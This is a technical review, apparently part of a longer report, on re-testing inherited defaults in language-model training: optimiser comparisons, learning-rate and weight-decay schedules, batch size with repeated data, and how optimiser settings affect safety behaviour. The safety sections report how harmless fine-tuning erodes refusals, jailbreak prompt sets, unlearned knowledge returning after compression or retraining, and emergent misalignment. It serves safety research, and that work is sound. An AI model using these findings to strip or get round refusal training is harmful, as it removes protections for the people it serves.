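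Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared optimisers for language-model pretraining with equal tuning. Inventors of new optimisers had claimed that their methods trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, and sometimes faster. Many had used the GPT-3 recipe as their AdamW baseline, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. An optimiser that looks twice as fast as the usual baseline may therefore be no faster than AdamW with a better learning rate.

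They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on Llama-style models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The amount of training text ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the amount that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The tuning had three phases.

- In the first phase they varied one setting at a time over a grid, kept a new value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing helped. For AdamW they searched eight settings, including both betas, $\epsilon$, clipping and batch size. They did this for every optimiser in six combinations of model size and data.
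- The second phase covered six more combinations, but only for settings whose best value had moved with scale. AdamW had four of these (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate.
- For the third phase they fitted a formula to the best values found so far and used it to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. They report no such check for Muon, so its settings at the largest size are less certain.

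In one example from the first phase, doubling AdamW's warm-up to 2,000 steps lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch then lowered it to 3.263. Differences of this size matter when the rival optimiser's advantage is only a few hundredths.

To express a gain as a speedup, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss for different amounts of data, read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match the rival, and divided:

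$$\text{speedup} = \frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{rival}}}.$$

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, all multiply the gradient by matrices. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A speedup of 1.1 saves roughly 9% of the tokens, but training would take just as long if each step took 10% longer. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good code keeps the overhead below that. The lower loss also did not improve benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% on ten tasks and the Muon model averaged 66.98%.

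Jordan and colleagues had reported that Muon improved a speed record for training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35, which agrees well with Wen and colleagues' figures for small models. The larger claims look doubtful by comparison. *Muon* (2025), a paper on combining the optimiser with newer architectures, reports that Muon needs only 48% to 52% of AdamW's computation. The paper scales Muon's updates so that the two optimisers can share settings, but sharing settings does not ensure that both are equally well tuned.

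It is unknown whether the advantage keeps shrinking in larger models. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters, but the prediction is based on 16 runs at much smaller sizes. Training a large model successfully with Muon doesn't show that Muon is still better at that size, unless the developer also trained the same model with well-tuned AdamW for comparison.

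Some of the earlier errors came from judging unfinished runs. While the learning rate is falling, the loss curves of two optimisers can cross more than once, so the optimiser with the lower loss halfway through may finish with the higher one. Poor tuning can also make a new optimiser look worse than it is. Soap lost its advantage over a simpler optimiser at twice its best learning rate. Kron, another matrix-based method, needed a weight decay of about 0.5 instead of the usual 0.1 to beat AdamW.

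### Why careful comparisons still disagree

Two other comparisons of the same period reached different conclusions.

| Source | Largest model | Optimisers | Tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Morwani and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Adam and four main rivals | learning rate first, then other settings one at a time | all but plain gradient descent perform alike |
| Semenov and colleagues | 720 million | 11, including Muon and Soap | tuned near the Chinchilla ratio, then mostly kept for longer runs | AdEMAMix and MARS lead at the largest size |
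| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 11, including Muon and Soap | tuned again as size and data changed | matrix-based methods lead, by less at larger sizes |

The first result is easy to reconcile with the third, because Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2025) tested no matrix-based optimisers in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*. The alternatives to Adam they tested adjust each weight separately or use a compressed record of gradient sizes, and Wen and colleagues also found little difference among methods of this kind. Zhao, Morwani and colleagues tried learning rates about 3.2 times apart, which is too coarse to detect small advantages. They also found that changing $\epsilon$ made little difference, so this setting, which decided Choi and colleagues' image comparisons, seems to matter less here.

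The conflict with *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) is harder to explain. Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models, and at 720 million parameters AdEMAMix and MARS performed best. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of gradients to AdamW, and MARS is designed to reduce the noise in the gradients. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix and found only a small gain from MARS. Semenov and colleagues also found that AdamW overtook Soap in long runs, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Soap's advantage grew with more data.

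Differences in tuning could explain this. Semenov and colleagues mostly kept settings from shorter runs when they trained for longer, which puts any optimiser whose best settings change with run length at a disadvantage. In their own long runs, for example, Soap beat AdEMAMix until they re-tuned AdEMAMix's slow average, and then AdEMAMix beat Soap. They also fixed the batch size in each comparison, while Wen and colleagues searched over it. For long runs, Wen and colleagues' answer deserves more weight, though neither group has tested the other's explanation.

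Semenov and colleagues also traced an earlier result to inherited settings. Soap's inventors had found it faster than AdamW when they used values from a popular codebase, including a very small weight decay and a final learning rate of 10% of the peak. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a final rate of 1% of the peak, a 583-million-parameter model trained better with AdamW than with Soap.

Versions of an optimiser that share a name can perform differently. The original Muon, which had no weight decay on its matrices, did worse than AdamW at small batch sizes. The version with weight decay did much better at every batch size.

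These experiments also bear on AdamW's $\beta_2$. When Semenov and colleagues re-tuned a 124-million-parameter model for a run of 16.8 billion tokens, 0.999 beat the inherited 0.95. Wen and colleagues' tuned example used 0.98. Together with Orvieto and Gower's runs, these results suggest that 0.95 is a poor choice for small models when $\beta_1$ is 0.9. Large models use much bigger batches and so take fewer steps for the same text, which may favour the shorter memory of a lower $\beta_2$.

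### A procedure for a fair comparison

The experiments above suggest a procedure that a developer can follow with limited computing power.

1. List the settings of both optimisers, and search them separately even where they share a name. Lion's best weight decay in Wen and colleagues' tests was about 0.6, against 0.1 for AdamW.
2. Tune the learning rate first, because it usually matters most. Give both sides a similar number of trials and publish the ranges searched. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, widen the range and search again.
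3. Choose the length of each run in advance and let the learning rate finish its decay. Compare only the final losses, and check that the gap exceeds the run-to-run noise.
4. Repeat the comparison at three or more model sizes and at least two ratios of data to parameters. Re-tune the settings whose best values move. The trend in the speedup is more informative than the speedup at any one size.
5. Convert the gap in loss into tokens saved, then into hours on the intended hardware.

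The same procedure works for a single setting inside AdamW, provided the developer re-tunes the settings that interact with it.

### Decaying the learning rate to 10% or to zero

The common recipe lowers the learning rate to 10% of its peak. The influential Chinchilla paper had found this slightly better than lowering it to zero, so the default had some evidence. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Cerebras re-tested the default by training hundreds of models with different schedules and peak rates. The table gives the validation loss of a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

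| Peak learning rate | Cosine decay to 10% | Linear decay to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 2.707 | 2.714 |
| 0.0005 | 2.634 | 2.633 |
| 0.001 | 2.598 | 2.590 |
| 0.002 | 2.590 | 2.573 |
| 0.004 | 2.604 | 2.571 |
| 0.008 | training failed | 2.605 |

With each schedule at its best peak rate, decay to zero is better by 0.019, or 0.7%, but its best peak is twice as high as the old default's. A developer who tested both schedules only at 0.0005 would see no difference, and one who tested them only at 0.00025 would keep the old default. Cosine decay to zero reached 2.574, so the shape of the curve matters much less than the rate it ends at.

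Bergsma and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced noise. Early in training, the model needs large steps to move far from its random starting weights. Later, the main obstacle is the randomness of individual batches, and smaller steps average it out over more updates. Longer runs spend more of their time in this later phase, so they should gain more from a full decay, and they did. With a 111-million-parameter model, decay to zero did worse at 2 tokens per parameter but 1.6% better at 200.

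Their most striking result is that the 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss after 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero than after 200 with decay to 10%, a saving of 60% in training tokens. This probably overstates the benefit. The runs compared all used one peak learning rate, tuned on a smaller model, and the best peak for the 10% schedule falls as runs get longer. For the smaller model at 200 tokens per parameter, the advantage of decay to zero was 2.8% at the shared peak rate but 1.6% when each schedule used its own best rate.

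Semenov and colleagues also found that stopping at 10% was clearly worse, but for cosine decay they preferred a final rate of 1% over zero. The two groups agree that 10% is too high for runs of normal length, and the evidence covers models of up to 2.75 billion parameters. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that the default lasted because developers tested schedules in short runs, or kept the old peak rate when they tried the new schedule. In one codebase, Bergsma's group first had to switch to more precise arithmetic, because training broke down at the higher peak rate that decay to zero needs.

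### Weight decay of 0.1 in long runs

Weight decay of 0.1 has held up better, though only at some run lengths. Semenov and colleagues compared it with 0.5 and with no decay on runs of up to 16.8 billion tokens. For AdamW, 0.5 worked best at every length except the longest, where 0.1 did. No decay was worse than 0.1, and for most optimisers the gap grew with run length.

The pattern fits the view of AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates, which reaches back about $1/(\gamma\lambda)$ steps. With a peak rate of 0.001 and batches of 131,000 tokens, both typical of these experiments, the figures are:

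| Length of run | Weight decay 0.1: 10,000 steps | Weight decay 0.5: 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 steps | 125% of the run | 25% |
| 128,000 steps | 8% | 1.6% |

In the shorter training run, a weight decay of 0.1 is too weak to clear out the earliest updates. In the longer one, 0.5 discards updates that would still have helped to average out noise. By the same calculation, 0.1 would average over only the last 1.6% of a 640,000-step run, the same share as 0.5 covered in the longer run, where it did worse. A developer planning a 640,000-step run at the same learning rate should therefore test values below 0.1. *Power Lines* (2025) builds on a proposal to make this adjustment systematic by changing weight decay, instead of the learning rate, as the amount of data grows.

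*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing against a constant weight decay coefficient for both AdamW and Muon. Weight decay in modern pretraining mainly controls the course of training, and the paper argues that a constant pull towards zero does this poorly. Its analysis predicts that the weights shrink steadily after warm-up with a constant coefficient, but settle at a roughly constant size if the coefficient is scaled. Re-tests that only compare 0.1 with other constants cannot detect an advantage from scaling.

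### Batch size when the data repeats

Some defaults are reasonable when developers adopt them but stop being reasonable when conditions change. Developers usually choose large batches so that many chips can work at once, and the advice that comes with large batches assumes that the model sees each text only once. As high-quality text runs short, developers have more reason to train on the same text several times.

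*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) re-tested batch size under this condition. The models trained repeatedly on a fixed pool of one billion tokens, with sequences of 4,096 tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes, and took the best validation loss.

| Model | Batch of 512 sequences | Batch of 64 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million parameters | 3.416 | 3.332 |
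| 474 million parameters | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.124 | 2.977 |

The gap of 0.147 for the largest model is far larger than the noise. When Min repeated several of its runs on three separately drawn pools of text, the standard deviation was at most about 0.003. Batches of 16 or 32 sequences did worse than batches of 64. Public recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048.

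The model with the large batch seems to do worse because it memorises its training text. Late in training, it has a lower training loss than the model with a batch of 64, yet it does worse on new text. Small batches give noisier gradients, and the noise seems to reduce memorisation. With a batch of 64, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 20 passes over the training data, compared with eight at a batch of 512.

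Small batches take longer, because a batch of 64 needs eight times as many steps per pass through the data as a batch of 512. The larger batch won under a short deadline, but with about four times as long, a small batch on 16 GPUs beat a larger one on 64 GPUs. Min tested nothing above 1.5 billion parameters or three billion unique tokens, so the best batch size for a large model is unknown. All the runs also kept AdamW's betas at 0.9 and 0.95. A $\beta_2$ of 0.95 gives the optimiser a memory of about 20 steps, which covers about 5 million tokens at a batch of 64 and 42 million at 512, so a search over $\beta_2$ might change the size of the gap.

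Three other settings affected the loss once the data repeated. Repacking the documents into new sequences on every pass lowered it, as did applying weight decay to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. Using one matrix for both the embeddings and the output layer lowered it further when combined with that decay. Together these changes reduced the largest model's loss from 2.977 to 2.946 at a batch size of 64, and from 3.124 to 3.030 at 512. Min then looked up the defaults for these settings in nine open-source training codebases.

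| Codebase | Order of repeated data | One matrix for embeddings and output | Weight decay on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLM | identical on every pass | no | yes |
| Marin / Levanter | identical on every pass | no | no |
| olmo-core | sequences shuffled | no | no |
| LLM Foundry MPT | sequences shuffled | yes | no |
| Hugging Face Trainer | sequences shuffled | depends on the model | no |
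| Meta Lingua | sequences shuffled | no | yes |
| Pythia / GPT-NeoX | documents repacked | no | yes |
| Megatron-LM | documents repacked | yes | yes |
| NeMo Megatron Bridge | documents repacked | depends on the model | yes |

Only Megatron-LM has all three better settings by default, and Min found that developers had generally not chosen these defaults with repetition in mind. The three ways of ordering the data are equivalent in a single pass, so nobody had a reason to compare them. With repeated data and a batch of 512, the best loss was 3.205 with the same order in every pass, 3.124 with shuffling and 3.064 with repacking. A developer who moves from one pass to several can therefore lose more from the codebase's data loader than the reported gain from many published optimisers.

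## Checking whether optimiser settings change safety behaviour

Two optimisers can produce models that have the same loss but respond differently to a harmful request, because many different sets of weights reach nearly the same loss. The optimiser helps determine which set a training run ends with.

### Equal loss, different models

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The model a developer gets then depends on choices made for other reasons, such as the random seed or the optimiser. Safety behaviour is especially likely to differ between these models because harmful requests are a tiny part of the text on which developers measure loss.

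Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, measured the effect on forecasts of share-price volatility. They trained four kinds of network with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and Muon, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every pairing. To separate the optimiser's effect from run-to-run noise, they divided the typical distance between the predictions of two optimisers, $C_{AB}$, by the typical distance between repeated runs of each one, $W_A$ and $W_B$:

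$$R_{AB} = \frac{C_{AB}}{(W_A+W_B)/2}.$$

For Adam and Muon, this ratio was 2.08 on the simplest network but only 1.13 on a transformer. The researchers then gave each pair of optimisers the same starting weights and data order. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser mattered more than rerunning the same one. The exception was Adam against Muon on a transformer, the comparison closest to language models. The study is good evidence that the effect exists, but not that it is large in language models.

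Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that developers should choose an optimiser partly for the kind of model it produces. In an experiment on forgetting, they trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, with the pixels shuffled differently in each. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that takes into account how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. They tuned each optimiser separately and used test error to decide when to end each task. The network trained with Shampoo did best across the three tasks because it forgot less of the earlier ones. Its internal activations also occupied fewer directions, and they believe this leaves less for later tasks to disturb.

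Safety training followed by fine-tuning is also a sequence of tasks, so an optimiser that reduces forgetting might preserve refusals better. The experiment is too small to establish that, and Pascanu and colleagues compare their examples to thought experiments.

### Muon's effect on what a model learns

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple solutions before complex ones. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then adds weaker ones. A simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same speed, which saves time but skips the simpler solutions that gradient descent passes through.

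Those simpler solutions can be useful. In one task, seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and seven outputs all had to produce the same four answers through a shared layer. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with SGD learned the common rule and also got the other 35 pairings right. The network trained with simplified Muon fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the rest, because it had memorised each pairing separately. A small transformer trained with full Muon also failed to generalise to related data, while one trained with SGD succeeded.

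In another experiment, images of digits had a single added pixel whose position gave away the answer. SGD relied more on the digit's shape than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but did worse than Muon when the pixel was bright, because the pixel had become the strongest pattern. Which optimiser is better at avoiding shortcuts therefore depends on the data.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* reports a more favourable result. Its experiments tested image models on corrupted pictures, and language models of 124 and 354 million parameters on corrupted text. Models trained with Muon coped better than those trained with Adam, and also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks.

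These results are compatible. Dragutinović and colleagues mostly compared Muon with SGD, whereas the language-model experiments in the other paper compared it only with Adam, because SGD trains such models poorly. Coping with corrupted text is also a different skill from handling unseen combinations. In both papers, Muon's representations use more directions. The extra directions held memorised answers in the task with 49 pairings, but in the language models they seem to have held features that later tasks could use.

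Neither paper tested refusals. A model can learn to refuse by recognising harmful intent or by reacting to words that often occur in harmful requests, which is a shortcut like the pixel. If the pixel result also applies to refusals, Muon's effect will depend on how strongly those words predict refusal in the safety data, so results from one dataset may not hold for another.

### Adam and the directions of features

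The optimiser may also affect how easily researchers can inspect a model. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to something recognisable. They often look in the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer. The architecture gives the stream's individual coordinates almost no special role. In principle, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes.

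Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that trained transformers nevertheless favour particular coordinates. They ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes and provisionally blamed Adam. The form of the update makes this plausible. Suppose $G$ is the gradient of a matrix that writes to the stream and $R$ is a rotation, so that the gradient in the rotated space is $RG$. SGD's update simply rotates with it. So does Muon's, because $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives $RG = (RU)\Sigma V^\top$, and the update changes from $UV^\top$ to $RUV^\top$. Adam divides every entry by its own recent size, and in general

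$$\frac{RG}{\sqrt{(RG)^2}} \neq R\,\frac{G}{\sqrt{G^2}},$$

where the squares, roots and divisions apply entry by entry. With Adam, the result therefore depends on which coordinates the developer happened to use.

If Adam is the cause, models trained with Muon should favour particular coordinates less. Some preference would probably remain, since developers still train the embeddings with AdamW. Interpretability methods that read single coordinates of the residual stream may work less well on these models, so researchers should retest them before relying on them to find deception or hidden knowledge. Methods that search for directions at any angle should be less affected. Neurons inside the feed-forward block still have individual roles under any optimiser, because the activation function acts on each one separately.

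### Harmless fine-tuning and unsafe replies

The most direct evidence on safety compares settings within AdamW, not different optimisers. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, suspected that poor settings caused much of this damage. They started from the settings of an influential study by Qi and colleagues, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 8 per GPU. They then varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and number of batches whose gradients they summed before each update.

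For the main results, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, two datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave it 520 harmful requests. A reply counted as safe if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "unethical". GPT-4o also rated the model's answers to ordinary questions for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Fine-tuning data | Method | Unsafe replies | Usefulness |
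|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | inherited settings | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| Dolly | tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 |
| Dolly | weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | inherited settings | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | tuned settings | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | weight averaging | 3.08% | 5.38 |

On Dolly, tuning the optimiser settings reduced the number of unsafe replies from 83 to 24, far more than chance variation between prompts would explain. It also reduced unsafe replies from 63% to 13% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49% to 18% for Phi-3. Lower learning rates and larger batches generally helped. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the rate of unsafe replies stayed high regardless of the number of training passes.

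Kim and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the weights. When they added random noise to the original model's weights, it stopped refusing at a noise level that only slightly reduced its usefulness. Fine-tuned models whose weights had moved further from the original also tended to give more unsafe replies. Settings that let a model learn the task with less movement should therefore preserve more of its refusals.

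Tuning solved only part of the problem. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, the Llama model's rate of unsafe replies fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Its score on tricky but harmless prompts also fell, from 80% to 75%, so part of the gain may come from the model refusing more often in general. The choice of data also mattered, as the rate of unsafe replies was at most 0.2% after fine-tuning on the Orca instruction set.

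The weight-averaging method keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it at each step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{EMA},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

Kim and colleagues average the weights to keep the model close to its original weights, but the formula cannot do that at their preferred value of $\eta = 0.25$. The original model's share of the average is $0.25^t$, about one in a million after ten steps, so the averaged weights would be almost identical to the latest ones. The results would make more sense if the code repeatedly mixed the original weights back in, so the code is worth checking before using the method. The method's advantage over tuning on Dolly is also small, at 14 unsafe replies against 24.

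### Whether the damage is inherent

Other researchers see the loss of safety as inherent in fine-tuning. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that a model's refusals depend on a small number of sensitive directions in the space of weights. Fine-tuning on mathematics may start out at right angles to these directions, so it seems harmless at first. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and this can bend the path towards the sensitive directions. If $\theta^*$ is the original model, $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and $\nabla g$ the matrix of its derivatives, then after a short training time $t$

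$$\theta(t)-\theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term causes no movement along the sensitive directions, but the second may. If it does, that movement grows as $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of the movement, so it grows as $t^4$. This would explain why safety can seem stable and then fail suddenly.

The damage that Springer and colleagues call inevitable follows only if the curvature points in a harmful direction, which they did not measure in their experiments because the calculation takes too much compute. The claimed minimum damage also does not follow from their proof, because its approximation of the damage leaves an error of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small.

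Even if the $t^4$ law holds, it supports tuning. Here $t$ is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving $t$ would cut the predicted damage to a sixteenth, but would cut the early improvement on the task only by about half.

The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, but AdamW's first step can move in a sensitive direction even when the gradient is at right angles to it. For example, a gradient of $(1, 0.1)$ is at right angles to a sensitive direction of $(0.1, -1)$, since $0.1 - 0.1 = 0$. Adam's first step rescales both entries of the gradient to the same size, giving $(1, 1)$, whose dot product with the sensitive direction is $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$. A defence that checks only the gradient would miss this movement.

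The damage to safety varied widely in the paper's experiments. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, training either all the weights or only small added matrices, a method called LoRA that uses fewer computing resources. Another model then rated the harmfulness of their replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
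|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the Llama model trained with LoRA on summaries or mathematics scored no worse than the original. They report only one learning rate for each model, $10^{-4}$ for Qwen and $5\times10^{-5}$ for Llama. These rates are 5 and 2.5 times the one that Kim and colleagues started from and found too damaging, so better settings might have prevented some of the increase in harmfulness.

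Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits for two protective methods. The first adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data with a weight of $\lambda$. They prove that the resulting loss of performance on the new task is at most

$$\lambda \sum_{x} \hat D(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big),$$

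where the sum covers only prompts that can occur in both the safety data and the task data. $\hat D(x)$ is how often the prompt occurs in the safety data, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the answers wanted by the two datasets differ. If no prompt can occur in both, the limit is zero. A model flexible enough to learn both sets of answers then has no trade-off to make. The second method keeps the weights within a set distance of the original model, and here the possible loss of safety shrinks with that distance.

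These results set an upper limit on the losses. To show that some loss is unavoidable, Chen and colleagues would need to prove a lower limit above zero. Their experiments measured "safety" as the loss on Orca, a general instruction dataset, so they did not test whether models refuse harmful requests.

Some of the lost safety may also be recoverable. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts late layers that turn it into a refusal. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly concludes that safety behaviours are "not erased but shifted" and proposes a way to restore them.

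On present evidence, inherited settings make fine-tuning on harmless data more damaging to safety than it has to be. Whether a developer can avoid the damage completely probably depends on the model and the data. The WildJailbreak result does not settle this, because Kim and colleagues give no score for the model before fine-tuning, and some of the remaining 49% may have been present then.

### Reading safety scores alongside capability

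A model can also score well on safety because it has learned little from fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, therefore recommend choosing settings by performance on a task with checkable answers, then measuring safety. They fine-tuned four models of one to eight billion parameters with LoRA on five datasets. After each of five training passes, they gave the models 1,840 unsafe prompts.

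Harmful replies generally became more common in the first one or two passes and then declined. By the last pass, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe on average as before fine-tuning. A study that stops training early may therefore test a model when it is least safe. Springer and colleagues' runs on 100 examples were much shorter than one of these passes, though it is unclear whether longer training would have helped there.

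Llama models with eight billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems, illustrate why capability matters. After training, the SafeLoRA method adjusts the weight changes to preserve safety.

| Model | Correct answers | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| most accurate with LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| safest with SafeLoRA | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| most accurate with SafeLoRA | 67.8% | 3.2% |

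The safest model gained less than four points of accuracy from fine-tuning. The most accurate SafeLoRA model was almost as safe and kept nearly all of the accuracy improvement. Choosing a model by its safety score alone would therefore give up accuracy for little extra safety.

Safety scores can be wrong. After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model often answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, a rough indicator of whether replies are coherent text. Scores also depend on the choice of test. Llama trained on mathematics was safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another.

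These problems also affect Kim and colleagues' results. Their list of safe phrases includes "As an" and "illegal", so a harmful answer containing either one counts as safe, while a meaningless reply can count as unsafe. A second measure, in which GPT-4o rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, also improved with tuning on Dolly, from 1.59 to 1.34. But the main results give no usefulness score for the model before fine-tuning, so readers cannot tell whether the training made it more useful.

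### Optimisers and the removal of knowledge

Developers sometimes use unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. The knowledge often returns after someone fine-tunes the model again or compresses it. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the optimiser affects how durable the removal is. The study kept the unlearning objective the same and compared optimisers that use different amounts of gradient information.

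- Sophia also uses estimates of the loss's curvature.
- Adam uses the gradient at full precision.
- 8-bit and 1-bit Adam use compressed versions. The 1-bit version keeps only the sign of each weight's update.
- Zeroth-order methods compute no gradient. They make small changes to the weights and observe how the loss changes.

In one test, Lang and colleagues removed passages from *Harry Potter* books and BBC news articles from two seven-billion-parameter models, then compressed the weights to 4 bits. Before compression, all four gradient-based optimisers had removed the text about equally well. Afterwards, much more of it returned with Adam and Sophia than with 1-bit Adam, and Sophia did worst. They also tested resistance to retraining, typically with 100 steps on some of the removed text. They found that removal with zeroth-order methods was durable but less precise, so they combined these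 methods with gradient-based updates. The combination also made removal more durable on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

Lang and colleagues suggest that less precise updates lead to solutions that are harder to disturb, but the size of the updates could also explain the compression result. Storing a weight in 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, so rounding often erases a small change from unlearning. At the same learning rate, 1-bit Adam moves every weight by the full step, whereas Adam moves weights with inconsistent gradients much less. They cite earlier work in which raising the learning rate alone made unlearning more resistant to compression. A fairer test would compare optimisers after they have moved the weights by the same total distance.

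If distance is the explanation, no single setting is safest for every purpose. Small changes help preserve refusals during ordinary fine-tuning, but larger ones may be needed to remove knowledge lastingly. A developer who copies a learning rate from one task to the other could make either result worse.

### The missing comparison of AdamW and Muon

No published study appears to compare AdamW and Muon directly on misaligned behaviour, although developers already train large models with Muon. The simplest test would be to fine-tune an open model with each optimiser, but the result would be misleading. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) point out in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that most open models were pretrained with Adam, and that switching to Muon for fine-tuning makes them perform worse. The mismatch disrupts what the model learned in pretraining, and larger updates disrupt it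 more. A rise in unsafe replies could therefore come from the mismatch rather than from Muon itself.

A better experiment would vary the optimiser in both stages.

1. Pretrain models of about one billion parameters on the same text, half with AdamW and half with Muon. Tune each optimiser separately, use at least three seeds for each, and compare models with the same validation loss.
2. Give every model the same safety training, once with AdamW and once with Muon. This produces four combinations of optimisers.
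3. Fine-tune copies of each model on mathematics problems, and other copies on bad medical advice. Narrow training of the second kind can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Try several learning rates.
4. At every checkpoint, measure task accuracy, the coherence of replies, harmful replies according to two different judges, and refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Compare models at equal task accuracy.
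5. Count the prompts on which two models disagree about refusing, and divide by the number on which repeated runs of the same recipe disagree. This adapts Cortesi and colleagues' ratio to refusals.

If the models pretrained with Muon behave differently whichever optimiser the developer uses afterwards, the difference comes from pretraining. If only the models trained with two different optimisers do badly, the mismatch is the cause, and developers should keep the same optimiser throughout or limit the size of the updates. Qu and colleagues found that LoRA, which restricts the updates, reduced the gap between the optimisers. The experiment could miss small effects, because with 1,840 prompts and a harmful-reply rate of about 5%, the margin of error for each model is about one percentage point, even without variation between seeds.

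Pretraining would use most of the computing power. Researchers who already have matched models, such as the 1.2-billion-parameter ones that Wen and colleagues trained with AdamW and Muon, could skip to the second step. A developer who only wants to check the settings of a planned fine-tuning run needs much less computing power. The usual search for a good learning rate produces a set of models, and the developer can run the safety tests on all of them before choosing one.

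## Examining an inherited tokeniser

A tokeniser is hard to replace once a model has been trained, unlike a learning rate, which a developer can change when fine-tuning. Many developers nevertheless download an existing tokeniser whole and inherit its old design decisions.

### From file compression to GPT-2

Byte-pair encoding began as a way to save disk space. Gage (1994), in *A New Algorithm for Data Compression*, replaced the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes in a file with a single byte that the file did not use, then repeated the step until no further compression was possible. Gage's own example takes two merges:

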